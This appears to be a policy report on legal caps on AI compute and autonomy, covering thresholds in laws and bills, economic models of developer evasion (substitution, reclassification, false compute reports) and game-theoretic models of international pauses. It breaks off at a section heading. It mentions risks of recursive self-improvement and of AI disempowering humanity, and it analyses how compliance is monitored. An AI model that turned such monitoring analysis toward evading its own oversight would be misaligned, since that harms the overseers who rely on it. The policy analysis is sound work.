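# Mandated caps on AI developers' compute and autonomy, and whether they change conduct or only reports

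## What compute and autonomy caps are, and what counts as complying

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or on the hardware the developer may own or run for that purpose. An autonomy cap limits what an AI system can do, or is allowed to do, without a person's approval or involvement. Most existing AI law instead lets developers build what they like but imposes duties, such as testing and reporting, for the largest systems. Interest in caps grew in 2026, when members of the US Congress introduced bills to freeze data-centre construction and to halt the training of the most advanced models. No country is known to have a general cap of either kind in force.

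The argument for a cap rests on the assumption that a capped developer will do less of what the cap is meant to limit. That may be right, but the developer may instead reach the same end by means that nobody counts, describe the work so that the rule doesn't cover it, or file a false figure. Telling these responses apart first requires knowing what the cap counts.

### Counting compute

Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model. Inference compute is the number the finished model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. Hardware capacity is instead a rate or a stock, which regulators can express in operations per second, chips or megawatts of electrical power.

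A count of training compute multiplies four numbers. Take a developer with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI processor of 2023 and 2024. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision typical of training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that the run achieves 40% of that peak, and that it lasts 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

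This cluster passes 10^25, a figure that recurs in the laws and bills below, on its 29th day. Reaching 10^26 would take it more than nine months, or about 29 days with ten times as many chips.

Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. For the standard kind of language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which by this estimate took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who has the chip logs as well as the size of the model and its data can check the hardware count against this one. The hardware count is uncertain because it depends on utilisation, which varies from run to run and which outsiders cannot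 see. Meta reported its own utilisation as between 38% and 43%.

A limit on training compute does not restrict inference, which uses little compute per answer but a lot in total. The same model needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, which an H100 could do in under a second at peak speed. Twelve billion such answers would use as many operations as a 10^25-operation training run.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

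The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law with a compute threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article does not limit training compute, but a provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The provider may also argue that its model should not be classified this way.

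California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much the same. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

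A threshold can come close to a cap when the duty attached to it is heavy. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would set up a federal testing programme for systems above 10^26 operations, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a third-party summary, gives the fine for non-compliance as at least $1 million a day. The developer could still train the system, but keeping it from the testers would bring fines larger than most companies would pay.

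### The caps on offer

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by permanently banning "artificial superintelligence", which it identifies by what a system can do, and pausing advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House bill generally treats a system as advanced if its training used at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a figure that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released. The pause would end when a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff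 and had issued safety rules.

The 10^25 figure is uncertain because it comes from press accounts. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes the pause without giving a number. So does their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. If the press figure is right, the pause would act as a temporary cap at 10^25, later replaced by a requirement for approval before release. The cap would also affect existing systems. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model is at nearly four times the threshold, so people could keep using it, but nobody in the United States could lawfully fine-tune it until the pause ended.

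The data-centre bill, S. 4214, limits hardware instead. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product approval, workers' share of the gains, electricity bills and several other matters, and expressly ended the freeze. The freeze covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts that have either dense server racks (20 kilowatts or more each) or liquid cooling. The 20-megawatt limit often cited in news reports is therefore only part of the second test, and a developer could not escape the freeze by building at 19 megawatts. Existing sites may go on operating, even above 20 megawatts.

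A 20-megawatt site can hold about 14,000 H100s if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Those chips can perform 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks, and newer chips would take less time. A freeze on sites therefore still allows a great deal of training on the hardware already installed.

The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering water, energy, noise, wages, cooling chemicals and more, and would let the department use subpoenas and inspections to check them. Oddly, the list leaves out the number of chips and the operations they perform. The bill sets no fine or prison term for breaking the freeze, though the secretary could make future permits depend on compliance.

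The strictest figures are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in Congress, and require monitoring of smaller ones. States would also register and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer with only unregistered hardware could hardly exceed the training limit quickly or by accident.

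| Instrument | Quantity and number | Effect | Status in December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute, 10^25 | Duties | In force | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Training compute with later fine-tuning, 10^26 | Duties | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute, 10^26 | Duties | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
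| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute, 10^26; cluster capacity, 10^20 per second | Reporting | Rescinded in 2025 | No fixed fine |
| S. 2938 | Training compute, 10^26 | Federal testing | Bill | At least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training compute, 10^25 (press accounts); capability | Pause and permanent ban | Bill | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of charter |
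| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | New or upgraded AI sites; 20 megawatts is one test | Freeze | Bill | None in the text |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training compute, 10^24 | Ban | Research proposal | Measures by other parties |

Neither congressional cap is close to becoming law. Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to both bills, reported in early November that neither version of the superintelligence bill had received a hearing, a committee revision or a vote. It counted 12 co-sponsors in the House for that bill and 20 for the data-centre bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats incoming majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But both bills lapse when the present Congress ends in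 early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump has also opposed federal limits on AI, and the new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override his veto.

Some binding limits on hardware already exist within individual states. New York has had a one-year pause on new hyperscale data centres since July 2026, and Texas has frozen environmental permits and grid connections for data centres since August while it audits them, according to Live Trading News. These limits restrict where a company may build, so one that wants more capacity can look to another state. US export limits on AI chips cap what buyers in China can obtain, but American developers can still buy as many as they can afford.

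### What an autonomy cap could limit

Autonomy has no unit as settled as the FLOP, and proposals that sound alike can limit quite different things.

A cap may apply to measured ability. The superintelligence ban is a cap of this kind, and its drafting shows how hard such a cap is to define. The summary that Sanders and Casar put out before introduction covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release in the Orlando Advocate describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. The earlier wording would cover a model that equals a good professional in many fields but is better in few, while the later wording probably would not. Both versions add a test of whether the system could disempower humanity, which no one can run directly. In *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl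 hapis önerisi*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, Caleb Max, who heads an industry association, argued that some executives could claim to have crossed the line already, which would turn the bill into a ban on AI in general. ControlAI, a campaign group, praised the same approach because lawmakers need not guess how a dangerous system will work.

A narrower ability cap could use a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A law might forbid systems that complete 40-hour tasks half the time. This limit is numeric, but the measured result depends on which tasks the testers choose and how hard the developer tries to get the model's best performance. OpenAI has proposed capability limits of its own, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a waiting period.

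A rule that limits a system's permission to act leaves its abilities unchanged but requires a person to approve certain steps, such as moving money or changing software that customers use. Complying means that someone approved each of those steps, which can be checked in an approval log. It is much harder to establish from the log whether the person understood the step.

Caps can also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design and train their successors. Casar told reporters that the bill bans "AI building AI", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). In the sponsors' release, however, he refers to halting "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Under a ban on the practice, a developer could keep a capable model as long as nobody used it for AI research, whereas a ban on the capacity would outlaw the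 model itself. TRT Haber's account fits the second reading, since it includes automating or greatly accelerating AI research among the abilities the bill lists as warning signs. Writing code is a large part of AI research, so it is not obvious how a company could build a strong coding assistant that lacked this ability.

A milder approach may have better prospects. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act in November to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. These would impose a duty rather than a cap, but someone would still have to decide how much human involvement counts as "little", which would also have to be settled before any later cap on the practice.

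### Why compute, and the trouble with it

Compute is an appealing measure compared with definitions like these, and Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case for it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer must plan its compute before training begins, so a regulator can act before the model exists, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. Arithmetic operations can be counted, and large runs leave physical traces because they need thousands of specialised chips from a handful of makers and a great deal of electricity. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

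Heim and Koessler recommend compute as an initial filter, an easy way to select models for closer review, which then determines what happens next. Using compute to set a cap needs further argument, because a measure that is good enough for a filter may not be good enough for a ban. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time to paperwork and testing, whereas a cap prevents the model from being built at all.

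The main objection to compute caps is that compute is only a proxy for risk. Two models trained with the same compute can have very different abilities, depending on their data and methods. A small model trained on genetic sequences may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertising copy, and Executive Order 14110 therefore set a separate, far lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer that kept to 10^25 could build in three years what takes 8 × 10^25 now. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, partly because models gain ability from techniques applied after the main training run.

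Live Trading News objects more bluntly that a threshold bans "a number, not a capability", and treats the yearly adjustment in the superintelligence bill as an admission of failure. The adjustment does not by itself show failure, because it could correct for the average improvement in methods, much as governments adjust tax brackets for inflation. But it cannot correct for differences in ability between models trained with the same compute, or for the ability developers add at inference by letting a model work longer on each problem.

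The same article predicts that laboratories would split their training across many smaller sites, and it lists real cases of training across several locations, including Microsoft's linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft gives land and power as its reasons, so the example shows that splitting is feasible but is little evidence of what a cap would cause. If the law counts operations, a run of 1.04 × 10^25 operations counts the same in one building as in twenty, though splitting makes it harder to detect. A limit on sites is harder to apply, because the U.S. Senate bill adds together a company's contiguous, adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites without specifying whether a fibre-optic cable between two states is a connection.

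### Four responses, one record

A developer above a cap can respond in four ways, or mix them. It can make a real reduction, doing less of what the cap is meant to limit. It can substitute, lowering the measured quantity while pursuing the same end by means the cap does not count. It can reclassify, leaving the activity as it was but changing its description or design so that it falls outside the rule. Or it can misreport, giving a false figure.

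Return to the 10,000-chip run, and suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The planned run, at 1.04 × 10^25, is slightly over.

A developer that makes a real reduction stops the run after 22 and a half days, at 7.8 × 10^24 operations, and accepts a weaker model than it had planned. A developer that substitutes stops at the same point, but then has the finished model use far more inference compute on each hard question, so that the product performs roughly as well as the longer run would have made it. A developer that reclassifies runs all 30 days, but declares the model complete after three quarters of them and records the remaining 2.6 × 10^24 operations as the development of a separate product. A developer that misreports runs the full 30 days as one project, but reports utilisation as 30% when it was actually 40%.

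These four developers all report the same figure, 7.8 × 10^24, which is under the cap, so a regulator who sees only the filings would mark them all as compliant. If an honest reduction and a false report would both produce a figure under the cap, then seeing such figures, however many, gives no reason to think one more likely than the other. A perfect record does rule out a developer that exceeds the cap and admits it. But the regulator would also see a perfect record if the cap were so high that no developer had wanted to exceed it, in which case the rule changed nothing.

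The way the law counts compute decides some of these cases. A rule like SB 53, which adds later fine-tuning to the original total, would put the reclassified run back over the line if the separate product were actually the same model with more training. It would not affect the developer that moved its effort to inference. That developer has broken no rule and reported nothing false, and whether it has complied depends on whether the cap is read as a limit on operations or on what the operations were for.

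Detecting each response requires different evidence. Chip logs or electricity meters that the developer does not control would expose the false utilisation figure. An inspector who could see the whole cluster over the month would notice that the two "products" came from one continuous job. Only a test of the finished systems would show that the model with the longer thinking time had lost little or no capability. To confirm a real reduction, a regulator would need to know what the developer would have trained without the cap, which meters cannot record.

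## What theory predicts a developer under a cap will do

Economists have long modelled how tax evaders, factory managers, teachers and polluters respond to rules, and a hypothetical example helps apply their results to AI. Suppose the law caps training at 10^25 FLOP and a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25. Assume that the extra 2 × 10^25 FLOP would earn it $500 million, and that the fine for a false report is $1.2 billion. These and all later figures for this developer are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The size of the fine is plausible, because the EU AI Act's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in sales.

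### The gain against the expected fine

The standard model of lawbreaking comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, which treats an offence as an ordinary choice. A person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility of the offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, and U the value the person puts on income. The model doesn't require offenders to be unusual people or to have perfect knowledge. They offend because their costs and benefits differ from other people's.

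If the developer is risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome, a false report is worth $500 million minus p × $1.2 billion. Obeying is worth zero, so the false report is more profitable whenever p is below about 42%. This assumes the developer keeps its profit even when inspectors catch it. If the regulator also confiscated the $500 million, the break-even probability would fall to about 29%. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the figure in California's SB 53, no probability of detection would be high enough to deter the developer, because even certain conviction would cost it only a five-hundredth of its gain.

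In Becker's model, the cheapest way to enforce the cap against risk-neutral offenders is a tiny chance of a huge fine. Raising the chance that an offender is caught and fined costs money for inspectors and courts, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing, because the state receives what the offender pays. For the developer in this example, a 1% chance of detection would deter if the fine were above $50 billion. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very heavy, as Becker points out, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

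Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. Raising the probability p by a tenth reduces the average payoff as much as raising the fine f by a tenth, but the higher probability deters a risk-lover more, and the larger fine deters a risk-avoider more. The estimates that Becker cites for seven felonies in US states usually showed a stronger response to probability, but it isn't clear that a company's board would respond in the same way as burglars and car thieves. A prison term, such as the 20 years in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also changes the incentives, because the executives who sign the report would bear the punishment while shareholders took most of the gain.

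### Effort moves to what nobody measures

Becker's rule compares the offence with the offender's next best option, which for an AI developer is often better than simply obeying. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the model to use here. An employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The paper's leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't measure. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating. In this report's terms, drilling is substitution and giving out the answers is misreporting.

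The model lets the agent divide effort among tasks at a personal cost C, and the principal pays in proportion to the measured result. With one measured task (1) and one unmeasured task (2), the best rate of reward for the measured one is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each task is worth to the principal, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. The key term is C₁₂, which is positive when more effort on one task makes the other harder. The best reward is then smaller, and it can even be negative, in which case the principal does better by discouraging a task it values.

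For a compute cap, the measured task is holding down training compute, and the unmeasured task is holding down the abilities a developer can add in other ways, such as more inference, better data or better methods. If engineers and money freed from the big training run go into those other routes, C₁₂ is positive and a strict cap leads the developer to add ability through them instead. But C₁₂ could also be negative, because researchers need large runs to test new methods, and a developer held to small runs might find fewer of them. The model doesn't determine which sign is correct for AI.

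Approval rules for AI agents raise the same difficulty. A heavy penalty for steps missing from the approval log leads reviewers to click "approve" more often, and perhaps to give each step less attention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for contracts without incentives is a weak argument against caps. Homeowners rarely pay a builder extra for finishing on time, although anyone can check the date, and they argue that this is because the builder would neglect other work in order to hurry. If that work is essential, the best contract has no incentive at all, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. But this result assumes that a builder on a fixed wage will willingly do a fair amount of work and divide it as the homeowner prefers, whereas a developer with no cap has its own plans for the compute. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is more useful to a regulator. When an employer cannot measure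 the main job well, it can restrict competing activities instead, as firms do when they bar salaried staff from outside business. A regulator could likewise limit total hardware, which training and inference both use.

### What easy substitution does to the reports

Assume now that the developer can obey the cap and then recover 60% of the lost value, or $300 million, by spending $100 million on extra inference and better data. Substitution is then worth a net $200 million, with no risk of a fine. Misreporting beats it only if

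$500 million − p × $1.2 billion > $200 million

which requires p to be below 25%.

| Chance of detection (assumed) | Payoff from misreporting | Net payoff from substitution | Best choice if substitution is impossible | Best choice if it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $380m | $200m | Misreport | Misreport |
| 20% | $260m | $200m | Misreport | Misreport |
| 30% | $140m | $200m | Misreport | Substitute |
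| 40% | $20m | $200m | Misreport | Substitute |
| 50% | −$100m | $200m | Obey | Substitute |

Easy substitution therefore makes reports more truthful. At probabilities between 25% and 42%, a developer that would have lied now reports honestly, because substitution is a safer way to get much of what it wanted. Each further $100 million of net value from substitution lowers the break-even probability by about eight percentage points.

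The chance to substitute also makes the cap less effective when enforcement is good. At a 50% chance of detection, a developer without a substitute gives up the whole $500 million advantage, while a developer with one gives up 40% of it before costs. If the value of the run tracks the model's ability, the second developer reports accurately but still gains most of the ability the cap was meant to prevent. When enforcement is moderate, substitution makes the cap more effective. At a 30% chance of detection, a developer without a substitute falsely reports a reduction in training compute and gives up nothing, while a developer with one actually makes the reduction and gives up 40% of the value.

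The same arithmetic applies to reclassification. Suppose the developer calls part of the run a separate product and keeps the full $500 million, with an even chance that a court rejects the label and orders it to pay $300 million. The expected payoff is $350 million, which beats substitution and also beats misreporting unless the chance of detecting the misreporting is below 12.5%. A vague definition of "training run" could therefore reduce misreporting more than many inspectors would, without making the cap any more effective.

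### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The multitask model covers a developer that responds to the cap deliberately, but most of these variants can occur without any such intent.

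In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the true target plus noise, so selecting on the proxy also selects on the noise. Training compute is a noisy proxy for ability, so a cap of 10^25 operations allows a brilliant model trained with 9 × 10^24 and forbids a mediocre one trained with 1.1 × 10^25. The extremal variant appears when people push a system outside the range in which the proxy worked. Researchers observed that ability rises with training compute among developers who were free to buy more. Developers held at the cap for years would train in unusual ways, and that relation might not hold for their models.

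The causal variant of Goodhart's law arises when a proxy and its target move together but the proxy doesn't cause the target. This is a stronger objection to approval rules than to compute caps, because compute does contribute to ability. Careful companies may have both fuller approval logs and fewer accidents, but a law that forces careless companies to keep fuller logs won't necessarily make them careful.

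Only the adversarial variant requires someone to work against the rule, and it includes substitution, reclassification and misreporting. A regulator who sees abilities rise while every report stays under the cap therefore can't infer that anyone has evaded it, since the other variants would produce the same pattern among developers acting in good faith.

### A cap or a price

If a quantity limit has these weaknesses, a tax on compute is the obvious alternative. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic comparison of the two approaches. With complete information the choice makes no difference, because for any limit there is a price that produces the same behaviour. Their effects differ when the regulator is unsure what compliance costs. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, Pizer's study of climate policy, explains that a price fixes the marginal cost of compliance but leaves the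 level of compliance uncertain, while a quantity limit does the reverse.

If every unit is worth the same, the developer's extra compute is worth $25 million per 10^24 operations, and a tax of $30 million per 10^24 would keep the developer at 10^25. But if the regulator has guessed wrong and the compute is worth $40 million per 10^24, the developer does the whole run and pays $600 million in tax. A cap, if obeyed, would hold the developer at 10^25 whatever the compute was worth, and at the $40 million value the developer would lose $800 million.

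Which mistake is worse depends on two slopes. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, restates the rule: use a price when the marginal benefit of control is flatter than its marginal cost, and a quantity when it is steeper. In the original model the advantage of a price is approximately

Δ = (σ² / 2C″²) × (B″ + C″)

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″, a negative number, is the slope of marginal benefit. A negative Δ favours the limit. Weitzman's example of an extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Naming a price for aircraft might bring too few, which would be a disaster, so ordering the flights is better even though it costs more than it need.

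On this reasoning, a compute cap makes most sense if danger rises sharply somewhere near the cap. If each extra operation adds about the same small risk, a tax is better. Nobody has measured how risk rises with compute for AI, and supporters and opponents of caps often seem to disagree about this without saying so. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, offers some support for caps by showing, with carbon as the application, that the best permit scheme beats the best tax when uncertainty about the slope of marginal abatement costs is too severe to assign probabilities to it. That description seems to fit AI rather well, though a result applied to carbon permits may not carry over to training runs.

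Regulators can sometimes choose between a price and a limit based on what they can monitor, before comparing the slopes of marginal costs and benefits. Weitzman notes that a price requires continuous measurement, while a limit may require only a pass-or-fail test. Inspectors can't easily measure the pollution seeping from an open-pit mine, but they can check which equipment the mine has installed. Similarly, an inspector who can't reconstruct a developer's exact FLOP count can still check whether its cluster was too small to reach 10^25 FLOP in the time available.

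All of this assumes that developers obey the limit. A limit backed by an uncertain fine works partly as a price. If the chance of detection is 50%, breaking the cap costs the developer $600 million on average. That deters the developer if the extra compute is worth $500 million, but not if it is worth $800 million and there is no good substitute. Unless the regulator can physically stop the run, it faces the same uncertainty about the compute's value that made the tax unreliable.

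### Next year's cap

Weitzman also notes that producers have an incentive to misreport their costs before the planner sets either a price or a quantity. The incentive is stronger if the planner resets the figure each year based on the previous year's results. Soviet factory managers learned that beating the plan would bring a harder one, so they took care not to beat it by much. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

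The House superintelligence bill could have the same effect if the new secretary based the yearly adjustment on what developers report. Suppose a developer finds a method that produces the same model with half the compute, and using it openly would save $40 million this year. If the secretary would respond by halving next year's cap, and the lower cap would cost the developer $150 million, the developer is better off keeping the method secret and continuing to use all the compute the law allows. A regulator would then see reports just under the cap every year, with little sign that methods had improved.

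The prediction holds only if a developer's results affect its future cap. If the cap were based on the average of forty similar developers, one developer hiding its results would barely change it. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so each one's report would have a large effect on the average. Congress could avoid the ratchet by fixing a schedule of caps years ahead, but the schedule would be wrong whenever methods improved faster or slower than expected, and Congress would face pressure to revise it.

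### Rival developers

The $500 million, treated as fixed so far, depends on what competitors do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the laboratories race. It would last 69 months if they followed a common rule, chosen to serve all three, on how much of their compute goes to research. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so risk falls much less than under the common rule.

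Gan takes the 18 months as an input, fitting the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose that speed, and the model then produces the 69 months. For a cap, the relevant result is the difference between restraint by one developer and a rule for everyone. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

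### Rival states

No one can bind two rival governments the way a government can bind the laboratories in its territory. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when each government would keep to a mutual pause voluntarily. In the scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop research on more capable AI but continue safety research. If one secretly resumes, the response window is the time the other has to find out and restart its own programme before the cheat gains a decisive position.

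In Gan's scenario, the follower's window is 12 months at the start of the pause, twice its six-month lag. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

The window then shrinks even though both countries comply. Chips keep arriving during the pause, and in the scenario compute doubles every six months. A secret programme launched in the second year therefore starts with the same abilities as one launched on the first day, but with far more hardware. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it began at month 12, and in 5.7 months if it began at month 24. An observer who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no change.

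Deterrence works much as it does in Becker's model. Gan assumes that each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperation and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7 over cooperation, while timely detection lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.2, so deterrence requires at least a 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, chance of timely detection. At that threshold, cheating has no higher expected payoff than cooperation, but a secret advance would still succeed about 68% of the time, which may not reassure a defence ministry.

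As the window shrinks, inspectors need to find cheating faster to keep that 32%, and faster monitoring costs more. At some point it costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating instead of racing, and the agreement is no longer worth having. With Gan's monitoring costs, this happens at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window falls below 6.89 months.

| Scenario | Last month at which cooperation holds |
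|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Fails from the start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Fails from the start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without changing the follower's catch-up time. The game stops applying at month 31.8 because from then on the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, not because cooperation breaks down.

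What a cap should count depends partly on the window, which shortens as the stock of chips grows. A treaty that limits only training runs doesn't limit that growth. A freeze on new data centres in both countries ought to make the window shorten more slowly, though Gan treats compute growth as given and doesn't model such a freeze.

### Limits in one country only

A cap that binds only the leading country's companies could make the world less safe. Gan models several domestic rules in that country while a follower country keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% if one ignores the follower. With the follower included, the same ceiling raises the global chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule that makes researchers work with an older AI model raises it to 87%.

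Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when its systems are most capable and most dangerous. The follower then catches up at a high level of capability, having done less safety research, so two very dangerous programmes exist for longer. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to the global figure rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

Not all one-sided limits have this effect. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers the global chance to 29%. A rule that holds research to 5% of compute throughout and gives 25% to safety lowers it to 41%. This rule is the model's closest equivalent to a compute cap, and it lowers the chance because it spreads the delay over the whole period and puts more work into safety.

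The perverse result also depends on the assumption, in Gan's main case, that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from both programmes. If each programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the global chance is 99% in the race, 99% under the risk ceiling and 97% with the older research model. One-sided limits then no longer increase the danger, but mostly because the chance is already close to 100% in the race.

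### What Gan assumes

The inputs deserve more attention than the precision of the results. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the rate of compute growth and a fixed 12-month window for the leader's own cheating. Gan also says that no evidence guides the values a country places on survival and on strategic control.

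Some of these choices strongly affect the result. If the leader's window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. The payoffs are based on milder risks than the rest of the scenario. With the scenario's own risks, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation then holds only between month 6.1 and month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation lasts until month 0.1.

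The follower also may not gain enough by cheating. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The threat is serious only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it before the other recovered. That may be true, but it is an assumption of the model.

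So "18.9 months" is best read as an illustration. The shrinking window is a more reliable result, because it follows whenever abilities stay frozen and the follower's research capacity keeps growing. Even when cooperation is possible, racing is also an equilibrium, because neither country wants to pause if it expects the other to advance.

### Three numbers that theory cannot supply

The probability of detection is hard to know even after a cap has been in force for years. A regulator that has caught five false reports may have caught five out of six or five out of five hundred. The developer doesn't know the probability either and acts on its own guess, so a well-publicised inspection could change its conduct without changing the true probability.

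The penalty is uncertain. A developer expects to pay less than the statutory maximum because prosecutors settle and courts reduce fines. But a convicted company might also lose customers, government contracts or its licence to operate, and these losses could be much larger than the fine.

The scope for substitution may matter most, and it is a fixed assumption in the models. If the developer could recover only 20% of the lost value for its $100 million, substitution would bring no net gain, and the developer would lie whenever the chance of detection was below 42%. If it could recover 90%, it would lie only when that chance was below 12.5%, and the cap would remove a tenth of the value of the extra compute. Nobody has measured the recoverable share for a developer under a general cap on training compute, because no developer is known to have worked under one.

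## How much an obeyed compute cap would slow AI progress

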